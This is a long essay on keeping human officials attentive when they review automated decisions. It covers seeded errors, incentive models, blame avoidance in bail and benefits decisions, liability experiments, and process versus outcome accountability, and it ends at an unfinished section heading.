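Airports have long used seeded errors. Baggage screeners check X-ray images for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Threat image projection inserts a stored picture of such an item into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the item, the system immediately shows that it was inserted. These false threats make screeners see threats more often, give them feedback they would otherwise never get, and let airports measure the share of false threats each screener detects.

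Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Although no bonus is involved, the threat of retraining works much like payment for catches, because it gives screeners a reason to look carefully that doesn't depend on how many passengers carry bombs.

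Evidence from airports is encouraging but limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt such a system may differ from others in other ways, and governments classify much of the performance data.

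Laboratory studies show more clearly why seeds might help. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when the rare ones are no harder to see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Most of the increase occurs because people become more willing to report that nothing is there. Feedback on every case can make this worse, because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find.

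Extra rewards help only up to a point. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted, and planting known errors among the cases raises the frequency of errors directly.

Becker and colleagues tested seeds on students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Students found a larger share of these ordinary targets when the researchers added 50 seeded images, each followed by feedback, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students received course credit, with no bonus for catches, so the improvement probably came more from their expectations than from any calculation about rewards. In a later experiment, seeds helped even without feedback, but only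 for the target that the researchers seeded often.

The benefit was also narrow. When students had to look for both a T and an O but the seeds contained only one of them, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that seeds drew people's gaze towards shapes resembling the letter they saw most often. A benefits agency that seeded only mistyped incomes might therefore train its officials to check incomes without helping them assess claims involving undocumented hardship.

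Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, obtained a less favourable result. They compared seeding with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Volunteers looked for faint shapes that stood in for tumours. Real targets appeared in 4% of images, and seeds raised the share of images containing targets to 44%. In the first of two experiments, people with seeds took an average of 23 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 14 seconds under double reading, but false alarms rose along with detections. Neither experiment produced convincing evidence that seeding improved sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

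The two studies made different comparisons, but the difficulty of the task also matters. Becker's students hardly ever mistook another letter for a T, so seeds were unlikely to cause false alarms. Chen and Howe's blurred shapes seem more like a benefits file with conflicting evidence. An agency that seeds such files should expect more wrongful overrides unless it also penalises them.

### Seeding live public decisions

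Planting a false refusal in an official's caseload can hurt someone, unlike showing a fake bomb on a security screener's display. If an agency changes the software's output on a real claim and the official misses the change, the computer system has to intercept the decision before it reaches the claimant. If interception fails, the agency will have harmed someone through a deliberate error. The claimant also has to wait while the official deals with an error that the software never made.

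Yin and colleagues suggest a second kind of seed: an old case in which the AI erred and someone corrected it. This avoids much of the risk because the original claimant already has a decision, and the error is one that the software really makes. However, the agency needs a stock of such cases, and they exclude errors that nobody noticed. An official who looks up the claim may also find the earlier decision. Invented claimants would have no earlier decision to find, but they would have no tax records either, so the agency would have to create records wherever a careful official might look. It would also have to intercept any letters she sent them.

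Seeds also take up working time. If they make up 5% of all files, an office with 10,000 real claims must handle about 526 fake ones. At 20 minutes each, these take about 175 hours.

The agency should tell its staff about the seeds and keep secret only which files contain them. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the seeds because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in practice. The incentive also depends on officials knowing how often seeds appear and what catching one is worth, since an official who has never heard of them has no reason to look harder.

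Screeners may be able to tell that a projected item is false. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from a European airport's threat projection system. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some false items seemed to pass through other objects, and some were in implausible hiding places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with the item in a bag.

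Screeners at that airport detected 88% of the false threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how well the screeners would detect real ones, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because people who do better on false threats also do better on a certification test.

Recognisable seeds distort incentives as well as scores. Yin and colleagues show that a worker's effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely the worker thinks it is to be a seed. Suppose the benefits official can recognise 80% of seeds at a glance. Only about 1% of the files that look ordinary are then seeds, and with a bonus of 10 her effort on those files falls to about 0.1. She would catch 82% of the seeds, which would impress her managers, but only 10% of the real errors.

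Seeded errors are particularly tricky to disguise when the output is an amount of money. If the seeded payment is only slightly wrong, a careful official may reasonably accept it, but if it is far off, she will spot it without checking. Yin and colleagues advise basing the size of the error on the margin of error the task allows.

### Choosing a less reliable system

An employer could also keep people attentive by giving them a system that fails more often. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) works out when that might make sense. In its model, an organisation and an employee must choose among projects whose values they don't initially know. The AI identifies the organisation's best project with probability E. Learning the projects' values takes effort from the employee, who succeeds with probability e and may prefer a different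 project from the organisation's best.

If the AI has the final say, the official's knowledge matters only when the AI finds no answer. She works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b, where E is the probability that the AI finds an answer and b is what she gains from her preferred project. If she has the final say, she works until that burden equals (1 − βE) × b, where β is the share of that gain she would get from the AI's choice. In both cases, she works less as the AI improves. She works at least as hard when she has the final say, because she can then use what she has learned even when the AI has found an answer.

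The employee's loss of effort can outweigh the benefit of better technology. Suppose effort again costs e²/2, b is 1, and the employee's preferred project is worth 80% as much to the organisation as its own favourite. With no AI, the organisation gets 0.80 of the best possible result. If it gives the final say to an AI that succeeds half the time, it gets 0.70. The AI must succeed more than 75% of the time for the organisation to do better than it would with no AI. A perfect AI is always worth having, and any improvement in the AI is worth having if the employee's aims differ enough from the organisation's or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

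Athey and colleagues also consider what they call an antagonistic AI, which is biased towards projects the employee dislikes. If she keeps the final say, she may work harder to avoid having to rely on its recommendations.

Public bodies have good reason to be wary of both ideas. In the basic model, an AI that fails makes no recommendation, so the employee knows she must decide without it. Benefits software that fails produces a wrong answer that looks like any other, and each additional failure concerns a real claimant. If the software's error rate rises from 1% to 10%, the official who earns 5 for each correct decision increases her effort tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, but the errors she misses in 10,000 claims rise from 95 to 500. The software would have to be wrong in more than 19% of claims before she missed fewer errors than at 1%, and even that assumes full effort catches every error.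 Seeded errors can make the software seem less reliable without reducing its actual reliability.

Knowledge at Wharton recommends a better option, a system whose weaknesses are predictable. Suppose the software makes ten errors in 10,000 claims, all of them among 100 claims that the official can identify in advance. The error rate in that group is 10%, so a reward of 5 per correct decision is enough to sustain an effort of 0.5 on those claims. The agency would pay about 475 in total. If the official didn't know where the errors were, the agency would have to pay almost 5 million to get the same effort on all 10,000 claims, and she would catch the same five errors.

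A slightly weaker AI may also help for reasons unrelated to effort. Alex Moehring of Purdue University found that radiologists often counted the same information twice because they didn't allow for the AI having looked at it too. He argues in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that an AI trained on information the person doesn't have can sometimes make a better team, even if it is less accurate alone.

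### Duty and careers

Critics may object that officials are not paid for each error they catch. Many agencies can't offer individual bonuses, and people who choose public service often care about doing it well. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but it offers no evidence about public officials. The experiments with seeded images also did not measure participants' sense of duty or career ambitions.

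The objection is strong if the bonuses are taken literally, but the models apply to anything an official values. Whether a sense of duty avoids the paradox depends on what she feels obliged to do. If she wants to spare claimants from errors and values each catch at 5, her effort is 5p, which falls as the software improves, just as it does with a cash reward. If she believes that an official should read every file properly, whether or not it contains an error, the error rate doesn't affect her motivation. An agency may be able to strengthen this second kind of duty by giving her enough time for each file and by treating careful reading as real work even when it doesn't change the decision.

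Career incentives are less likely to solve the problem alone. Promoting officials for accurate decisions has the same weakness as paying them for accuracy, because the software's correct answers will make almost everyone look good. Appraisals could instead count results on seeded errors, which airports already use to decide who must retrain. A scandal over a missed error can also end a career, much like the fine of 500. The official may then check more carefully, or she may try to avoid being responsible for any error.

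## Who gets blamed, and how officials protect themselves

An official who fears that one mistake could end her career may choose the option that is easiest to defend afterwards over the one she expects to be best. This is called blame avoidance, and management researchers call the resulting choices defensive decisions. At the benefits agency, an official who thinks a refusal is probably wrong might let it stand because the software recommended it, or she might pass the claim to a senior colleague so that someone else's name is on the decision.

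The argument that automation encourages such decisions has four steps:

1. Officials expect blame when a decision turns out badly, and they act to reduce it.
2. Following the system reduces the blame, and departing from it increases the blame.
3. People blame officials more for harm they can see than for harm that stays hidden.
4. Officials therefore defer to the system in ordinary times, and override it too often once a scandal has exposed its errors.

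Any of these steps could fail. Officials might care more about claimants than about reprimands, or the public might blame them just as much for following a machine's recommendation as for overriding it.

### Do officials act on the blame they expect?

American bail judges seem to protect themselves from blame by following an algorithm's advice to detain. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who had to win competitive partisan elections to stay in office. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This timing is hard to explain unless the judges feared voters. Rates of pretrial misconduct (failing to appear in court or committing an offence before trial) hardly changed, so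 the extra deference apparently did little for public safety.

In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested the motive in an experiment with 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each manager played the head of a walking-aid manufacturer and had to forecast next year's sales. An advisor, either a human marketing expert or an AI, suggested a figure. The researchers deliberately made this advice bad by using a method that lags behind a rising trend. Managers who missed by more than 10% would have to write a justification to the board, which would also question their competence. In half of the conditions, however, managers who left the advisor's figure unchanged would not have to justify anything, however wrong it proved.

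Managers who could blame the human expert changed the expert's forecast by 2.8% on average, compared with 5.1% for those who could not. They gave up some accuracy to avoid having to explain themselves, although the increase in their forecasting errors, from 17.0% to 18.4%, could be chance. Being able to blame the AI did not lead managers to change its forecast less (6.0% when they could, 5.2% when they could not). The exception was managers who felt at ease interacting with such systems, which the researchers took as a sign that they saw the AI as socially competent. When these managers could blame the AI, they changed its forecast by 4.5%, compared with 6.9% for the others.

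Managers sacrificed accuracy to shed responsibility, but most did not use the machine to do this, even though the rules guaranteed that it would work as an excuse. Aschauer and colleagues had expected managers to doubt that their superiors would hold an algorithm responsible. The experiment was small, with only 23 managers in the group that could blame the human expert, and the difference between human and AI advisors narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The stakes were also low. Managers could earn at most 67 cents for accuracy, and the justification they feared having to give was 200 characters long.

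### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The best field evidence that a machine's recommendation can protect officials from blame comes from Kentucky, where releases jumped in 2011 after a reform made judges consider risk scores and added recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores.

Before the reform, a court employee phoned a judge within 24 hours after an arrested person was booked into jail and described the case, often including a risk level of low, moderate or high. A checklist worth up to 24 points determined the level. From 8 June 2011, state law also recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without making them post money, which Albright calls lenient bail. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could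 override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

If recommendations only convey information, this one should have changed nothing, because judges could already hear the risk level. Albright contrasts this with a model in which judges care about their reputations. In that model, a judge demands money when

P(detention) × D < P(misconduct) × B

where D is what it costs the judge to have someone detained and B is the blame if a defendant released on lenient bail commits misconduct. Suppose a demand for money leads to detention half the time, D is 2 and B is 20. The judge will grant lenient bail only if the chance of misconduct is below 5%. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature and B falls to 10, she will grant it up to a 10% chance. The defendant is no safer, but releasing him is safer for her.

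Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the reform, lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants. A stricter comparison used defendants near the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. The gap in lenient bail across the cut-off widened by 6.2 percentage points, against a base of 16%.

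Part of that increase might have come from judges who had not asked about risk levels until the law made them part of every call. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusting for the other cases leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40% in marginal cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, although judges can hardly have learned anything new about them from a "low risk" label.

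The study shows that recommendations changed decisions, but the judges' motive is an inference. They may have done what the legislature asked, or they may have treated leniency as the new default. The 2025 paper describes the results as consistent with reduced liability. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright refers more cautiously to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". Some anecdotal evidence supports the blame explanation. After New York reformed bail, judges there routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Albright also cites a study of US immigration detention. Releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations, but the risk predictions changed at the same time.

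The judges may have been too harsh before, and the recommendation may have moved them closer to the right threshold, so their deference was not necessarily passive. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explore how a designer could use this effect. In their model, a mistake hurts the decision-maker more if she made it against a recommendation, so she follows recommendations more often. If she is reluctant to overrule a recommendation of the safe option, the algorithm should recommend that option less often and the risky one in some borderline cases. For a benefits official who feels safest refusing claims, the software would recommend granting some claims it would otherwise have recommended refusing.

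### Whom do the public and juries blame?

Officials may get less protection from public blame than they hope for. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two preregistered survey experiments about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation. In every version, the driver then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge decides alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and the advice is either probation or prison. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

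The first experiment pooled two American samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. The judge who followed the algorithm received slightly more blame than the judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale, so following it did not protect the judge from blame. The judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver also received more blame, by about 6%, and the difference between the two increases could easily be chance. Respondents blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither increase was statistically significant.

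Some respondents apparently saw agreeing with the algorithm as a failure to do the job, because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement. This view accounted for about two-thirds of the small increase in blame for agreeing, although Ozer and colleagues warn that the estimate is not very robust. When the judge rejected the advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than people with the least trust. An official whose managers greatly respect expert advice could therefore be right to fear overriding the algorithm, even if the average citizen would forgive her.

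Mock jurors were slightly more lenient toward a radiologist when an AI had made the same mistake, and much harsher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who was being sued after missing an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the story did not mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

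One possible reason the judge escaped this penalty is that a bleed is already visible on the scan, whereas nobody can see a future crash. Jurors may think a radiologist has no excuse for missing something a machine could find. They may also overestimate the machine. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the plaintiff fell from a half to a third when the researchers told them how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Bernstein says such figures also make people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict AI.

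Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up in which the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, 75% of mock jurors found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. The second look reduced blame even though the radiologist still got the answer wrong. These attitudes may change, since Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that perceptions of AI and their effect on human liability are changing quickly.

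Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report the newest experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases. They also surveyed 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults, repeating a 2021 study of American adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* All participants read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was, from 1 to 7.

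| Physician's decision | Dose given | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The bottom two rows describe the same treatment, and only the AI's advice differs. Americans and German physicians considered the nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, so the AI's advice gave the physician some protection from blame. German adults rated the two almost the same. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting its advice about equally, probably because the physician could cite either the AI or normal practice. Every group gave its lowest ratings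 to the physician who departed from both. Likewise, a benefits official is probably most exposed to blame when the software and the office's usual practice agree and she alone thinks they are wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Even in the mock-jury experiment, half the participants sided against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for its failure, even when that person had little control over what the system did. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

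One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. The automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them in an emergency, but public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

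A benefits official with two minutes per file is in a similar position. She has the authority to change any output, so she is on record as approving every error she missed. But if the system is much better than she is at detecting errors, she has only a small share of influence over the outcome under Douer and Meyer's model, and her share of the blame may be larger.

Elish's cases show how blame can fall on the nearest human, but not how often it does. If this happens regularly, following the system is less safe for an official than assumed in the second step of the argument. It would also give the agency a bad reason to appoint overseers, since they can shield it from criticism without preventing any harm. An official who realises this has good reason to escalate every doubtful claim or find another job.

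### Expected and actual blame

The Kentucky study and the judge experiments may both be right, because they measure different things. Ozer and colleagues measured the blame people actually assigned. But an official has to decide before anyone knows how the case will turn out, so only the blame she expects can influence her decision. Judges may accept lenient recommendations because they expect less political blame if they follow them, even if the public would blame them just as much.

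Officials' expectations of punishment can be badly wrong. If one wrongful override in fifty leads to a reprimand but officials believe that one in two does, they will behave as if the penalty were 25 times as severe as it is. Rare, memorable events can easily create such a belief. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. Average scores on a survey of the public will not reassure a prosecutor who remembers that case.

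The fear can also make people rely less on the system. Almog and colleagues cite experiments in which people ignored AI recommendations because they worried how they would look to others, even though nothing else depended on those impressions. In related research, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. An official who worries about seeming lazy or replaceable may override a correct output to prove she is doing something. The four-step argument leaves out this route to overcorrection, which can happen without a scandal.

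An agency that wants to change what officials expect to happen to them has to find out what they expect now. It could ask them what they think would follow a wrongful override and a missed error, then compare their answers with its disciplinary records. Publishing the records might help if the fears are exaggerated, but if they are accurate, the agency has to change how it treats officials. Legal protection for good-faith decisions will do little unless officials know about it and trust it.

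### Visible errors

Bail is the clearest example of why the visibility of errors matters. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody can prove it because he was never released. In benefits decisions, the visibility of errors is less one-sided. A claimant whom the agency wrongly refuses can appeal, but someone it pays by mistake seldom complains, so that error may surface only in an audit. The agency partly decides which errors become visible when it chooses what to audit and how easy to make appeals.

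In tennis, the machine checks the human, but umpires' response to Hawk-Eye review is still informative. Once review made their errors visible, their mistakes shifted towards wrong "in" calls, which led to fewer arguments when reversed than wrong "out" calls did.

Almog and colleagues also found that, within matches, umpires called more of the later close balls "in" after a review reversed an "out" call, and fewer after a review reversed an "in" call. The response to a reversed "out" call was 8.9 percentage points stronger. Reversals affected later calls more than challenges that upheld the umpire did, so umpires seem to have responded to being corrected, not just to the attention. Because players choose when to challenge, this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

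The shift made umpires less accurate on the hardest calls, though not overall. For serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. These balls travel at around 150 km/h, and an umpire who cannot see where one landed has to favor one call or the other. Something similar could happen to an official whose files contain too little evidence. Fear of exposure would change which kind of error she makes without helping her avoid errors.

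### After a child's death

The best evidence on how officials react to a scandal comes from child protection. American investigators decide whether to remove a child from home, and they can make the mistake of leaving a child in danger or breaking up a family needlessly. The studies below do not involve automated decisions, so they are evidence only about how public scrutiny affects officials.

Administrators have long believed that a publicised child death leads agencies to remove many more children from their homes. NCCPR (2024), an advocacy group critical of child removals, describes a chart that Jess McDonald made more than 25 years ago while running the Illinois child welfare agency. It showed removals spiking immediately after front-page stories about the deaths of children already known to the agency.

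Heath (2023) tested this belief across the United States in *Government Reactions to Tragedy*. Heath searched the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and found 60 episodes of unusually heavy coverage of a child's death. In the 24 months after an episode, first-time removals of children under ten rose by 19% relative to places without one. Most of the increase came from investigators' decisions about reports, rather than from extra reports by the public.

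Most deaths produced no surge in removals. About three children die from maltreatment each month in the average state, and Heath found no detectable reaction to less-publicised tragedies. Removals rose much less, or not at all, when newspapers ran fewer stories or kept them off the first five pages. A death reported on page ten can reveal as much about an agency's mistakes as one on the front page, so agencies seem to have been reacting to scrutiny rather than to information. Even heavy coverage does not guarantee a surge. Legislators in Minnesota did not seem persuaded by recent reporting, according to an NCCPR post titled "Not So Fast".

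It is less clear that the surges in removals were overcorrection. Heath estimated each child's risk of another investigation within six months if left at home. Removals rose most among the 10% of children at highest risk and did not rise among the 40% at lowest risk. Hospital stays for injuries and psychiatric conditions fell among children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, with roughly one fewer injury-related stay for every six additional removals. If investigators had been removing too few children before, the scandal may have moved them closer to the right threshold.

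However, removals of Black children rose more than those of white children at the same level of risk, which widened the gap between their removal rates by almost 9 children per 10,000. Heath also cites a Canadian study in which one publicised death led to more removals of older children, lower high school graduation rates and more reliance on welfare. Rutgers' *Study no link between foster care entry rates and child maltreatment deaths* describes research that found no sign that places with more removals have fewer such deaths. Removing more children may therefore fail to prevent the kind of death that prompted the surge. This is consistent with the fall in hospital stays, because deaths are much rarer than injuries and may have different causes.

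## Answering for results, for procedure, and for each disagreement with the system

After a scandal, an agency often promises to hold its officials more strictly to account, and must then decide what they will answer for. Managers can judge an official on how her decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or on how she reached them (process accountability). The agency can also impose a duty that applies only when she disagrees with the software, such as writing down her reasons or getting a supervisor's approval.

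### One claim under both rules

Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim because the tax record shows wages that the claimant didn't declare. The official finds an employer's letter in the file saying that the job has ended. She puts the chance that the refusal is wrong at 40%. Accepting the recommendation has an expected harm of 4.0 and overriding it 1.8, so she grants the claim. Her decision is sound, although there is a 60% chance that it will turn out to be wrong.

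Under outcome accountability, the official who approved the claim is faulted if the claimant was working all along, but a colleague who refused it without opening the file would not be. Under process accountability, the official is judged by whether she followed the manual. If the manual requires officials to settle any conflict about income by the tax record, her manager can reprimand her for relying on the letter, even if the claimant was entitled to the money. A colleague who follows the manual and refuses the claim is safe from reprimand, no matter how long the family goes without the money.

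Outcome accountability becomes fairer over many decisions, but only if managers weigh errors by the harm they do. In 100 claims like this one, the official who always overrides will do about 180 units of harm, and the colleague who always refuses will do about 400. A count of mistakes would make her look worse, with 60 to the colleague's 40. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, discuss a similar problem in intelligence work. An analyst who overestimates an enemy can plead that it was the right mistake, because underestimating it would have been far worse.

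They also describe how people game each kind of accountability. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the firm. Officials who answer for accuracy could similarly choose easy claims, if the office lets them. Process accountability can become a ritual in which people put their effort into convincing superiors that they have been rigorous. At the benefits agency, officials would then complete the checklist without reading the file.

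### Conformity and deviation

Experimental psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and become less likely to keep investing in failing projects. One proposed explanation is that people held accountable for outcomes are required to be right without being shown how, and the stress makes their thinking rigid.

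The same review gives a good reason not to expect these benefits in an agency. In most of the experiments, participants didn't know which procedures their evaluators approved of, so their safest course was to think carefully from several sides. Officials usually know because the agency has a manual, and following it is less work than thinking each case through and easier to defend.

The benefits of process accountability also depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which it consistently improved judgement on relatively simple tasks but not on more complex ones, where people have to interpret clues in combination. A benefits file can require a simple task, such as checking a date of birth, or a complex one, such as deciding whether a household is in hardship.

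Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied two opposite errors in one task. Participants predicted an outcome from several clues, learning as they went how far to trust each one. They could stick too closely to the rules (excessive conformity) or stray too far from them (excessive deviation). Process accountability encouraged excessive conformity, and outcome accountability encouraged excessive deviation.

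Two further studies varied the norms of the group. Self-focused norms weakened the tendency of process accountability to cause excessive conformity, and other-focused norms weakened the tendency of outcome accountability to cause excessive deviation. *Punctuated incongruity* argues that problems arise when norms and accountability encourage the same behavior, as when an office that values fitting in also judges people on procedure. *Systemic incongruity* (Patil, 2014) reports a matching pattern in a field study of working supervisors. Supervisors in offices that combined collectivist values with process accountability preferred employees who conformed, while those in offices that combined individualist values with outcome accountability preferred employees who deviated. Where values and accountability encouraged opposite behavior, supervisors showed no discernible preference.

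Conforming to a procedure amounts to passive deference, and deviating from it to overcorrection, only if the procedure tells the official to follow the software. If the manual tells her to open the file and compare the declared income with two other documents before she looks at the recommendation, she conforms by checking the case herself. Before an agency adopts process accountability, it therefore has to ask whether an official who followed its procedure exactly would find an error.

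### Ten months of forecasting

Most accountability experiments last a single session, which leaves participants little time to learn from their results. A research team ran a much longer test while competing in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency. Contestants estimated the probability of world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. In the season from August 2014 to June 2015, the team compared three accountability regimes, with 1,850 participants and 137 questions.

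All three groups had the same training in good forecasting practice. One group then received scores for accuracy alone. A second received scores for how they worked, based half on habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their written reasoning. A hybrid group received scores that weighted accuracy and working methods equally.

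The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.28, those of the hybrid group 0.30 and those of the process group 0.33. Outcome accountability did better than expected from earlier laboratory work, and its lead over process accountability was larger on questions that opened later in the season. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group, and those in the process group were only slightly less accurate.

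In every group, forecasters who reported applying the recommended practices more often were more accurate, so the practices seem to have been sound. Yet the people whose scores depended on those practices did worst. Perhaps they put some of their effort into looking careful. Process accountability did clearly help people explain themselves better. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the process group's explanations, compared with 8.2% of the outcome group's.

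The hybrid regime looks like the more useful model for a benefits agency, since it lost little accuracy and produced explanations that a colleague could use. The agency can't copy the outcome group's conditions. Every question in the tournament had a definite answer, and forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month, but an official may never learn whether a refusal was right.

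None of these forecasters was supervising a machine. Studies of people supervising cockpit automation have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. Accountability may work only when people feel accountable, or conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

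### Who is asking, and when

The tournament and the cockpit studies varied what people answered for, but it also matters whom they answer to. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said accountability helps only when people know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. In their 1999 review of the experiments, Lerner and Tetlock also wrote that the audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason for asking.

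Officials need to be unaware of their audience's views, because people who know them can simply adopt them. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability can lead managers to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department is likely to favour numbers and the creative department empathy, each in line with its own supervisors. Similarly, a benefits official whose manager championed the new software can easily guess which reasons that manager would like to read.

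Wording also matters, according to the 2014 review by Patil and colleagues, because "We ask that you explain" is a request and "you will be required to explain" is a demand. Process accountability may have looked good in the laboratory partly because it often meant an interview with someone who seemed interested in the participant's thinking, whereas outcome accountability sometimes meant only a cash bonus.

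A rule that a supervisor must approve every override fails on most of these points. The official has to defend a decision she has already made, and she can guess that the supervisor will side with the software unless she argues otherwise, whereas she faces no questions if she accepts the output.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Let k be what it costs the official to write a justification or get an approval, in the same units as her penalties F and M. If the duty applies only to overrides, her threshold becomes

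(F + k) / (F + M)

With F = 3, M = 10 and k = 2, the threshold rises from 23% to 38%. Any other equally burdensome work attached to overriding would raise it by the same amount. She will now let through an output with a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

The duty also makes checking less worthwhile. Without it, if the agency pays her R for each correct decision and the software errs with probability p, her best effort is pR. With it, each error she finds also brings a burden of k to correct, so her best effort falls to p(R − k). At an error rate of 10% and a reward of 5, a form with a burden of 2 cuts her effort from 0.5 to 0.3. Of the 1,000 errors in 10,000 files, she would catch 300 instead of 500. This loss is hard for managers to see because she writes nothing about the errors she misses.

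Privacy International, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that officials using a UK Home Office tool for prioritising immigration cases have to explain themselves in writing if they reject its recommendation but not if they accept it. The report concerns the tool's design, so it can't show how many recommendations officials would have rejected without the rule.

### The Allegheny hotline

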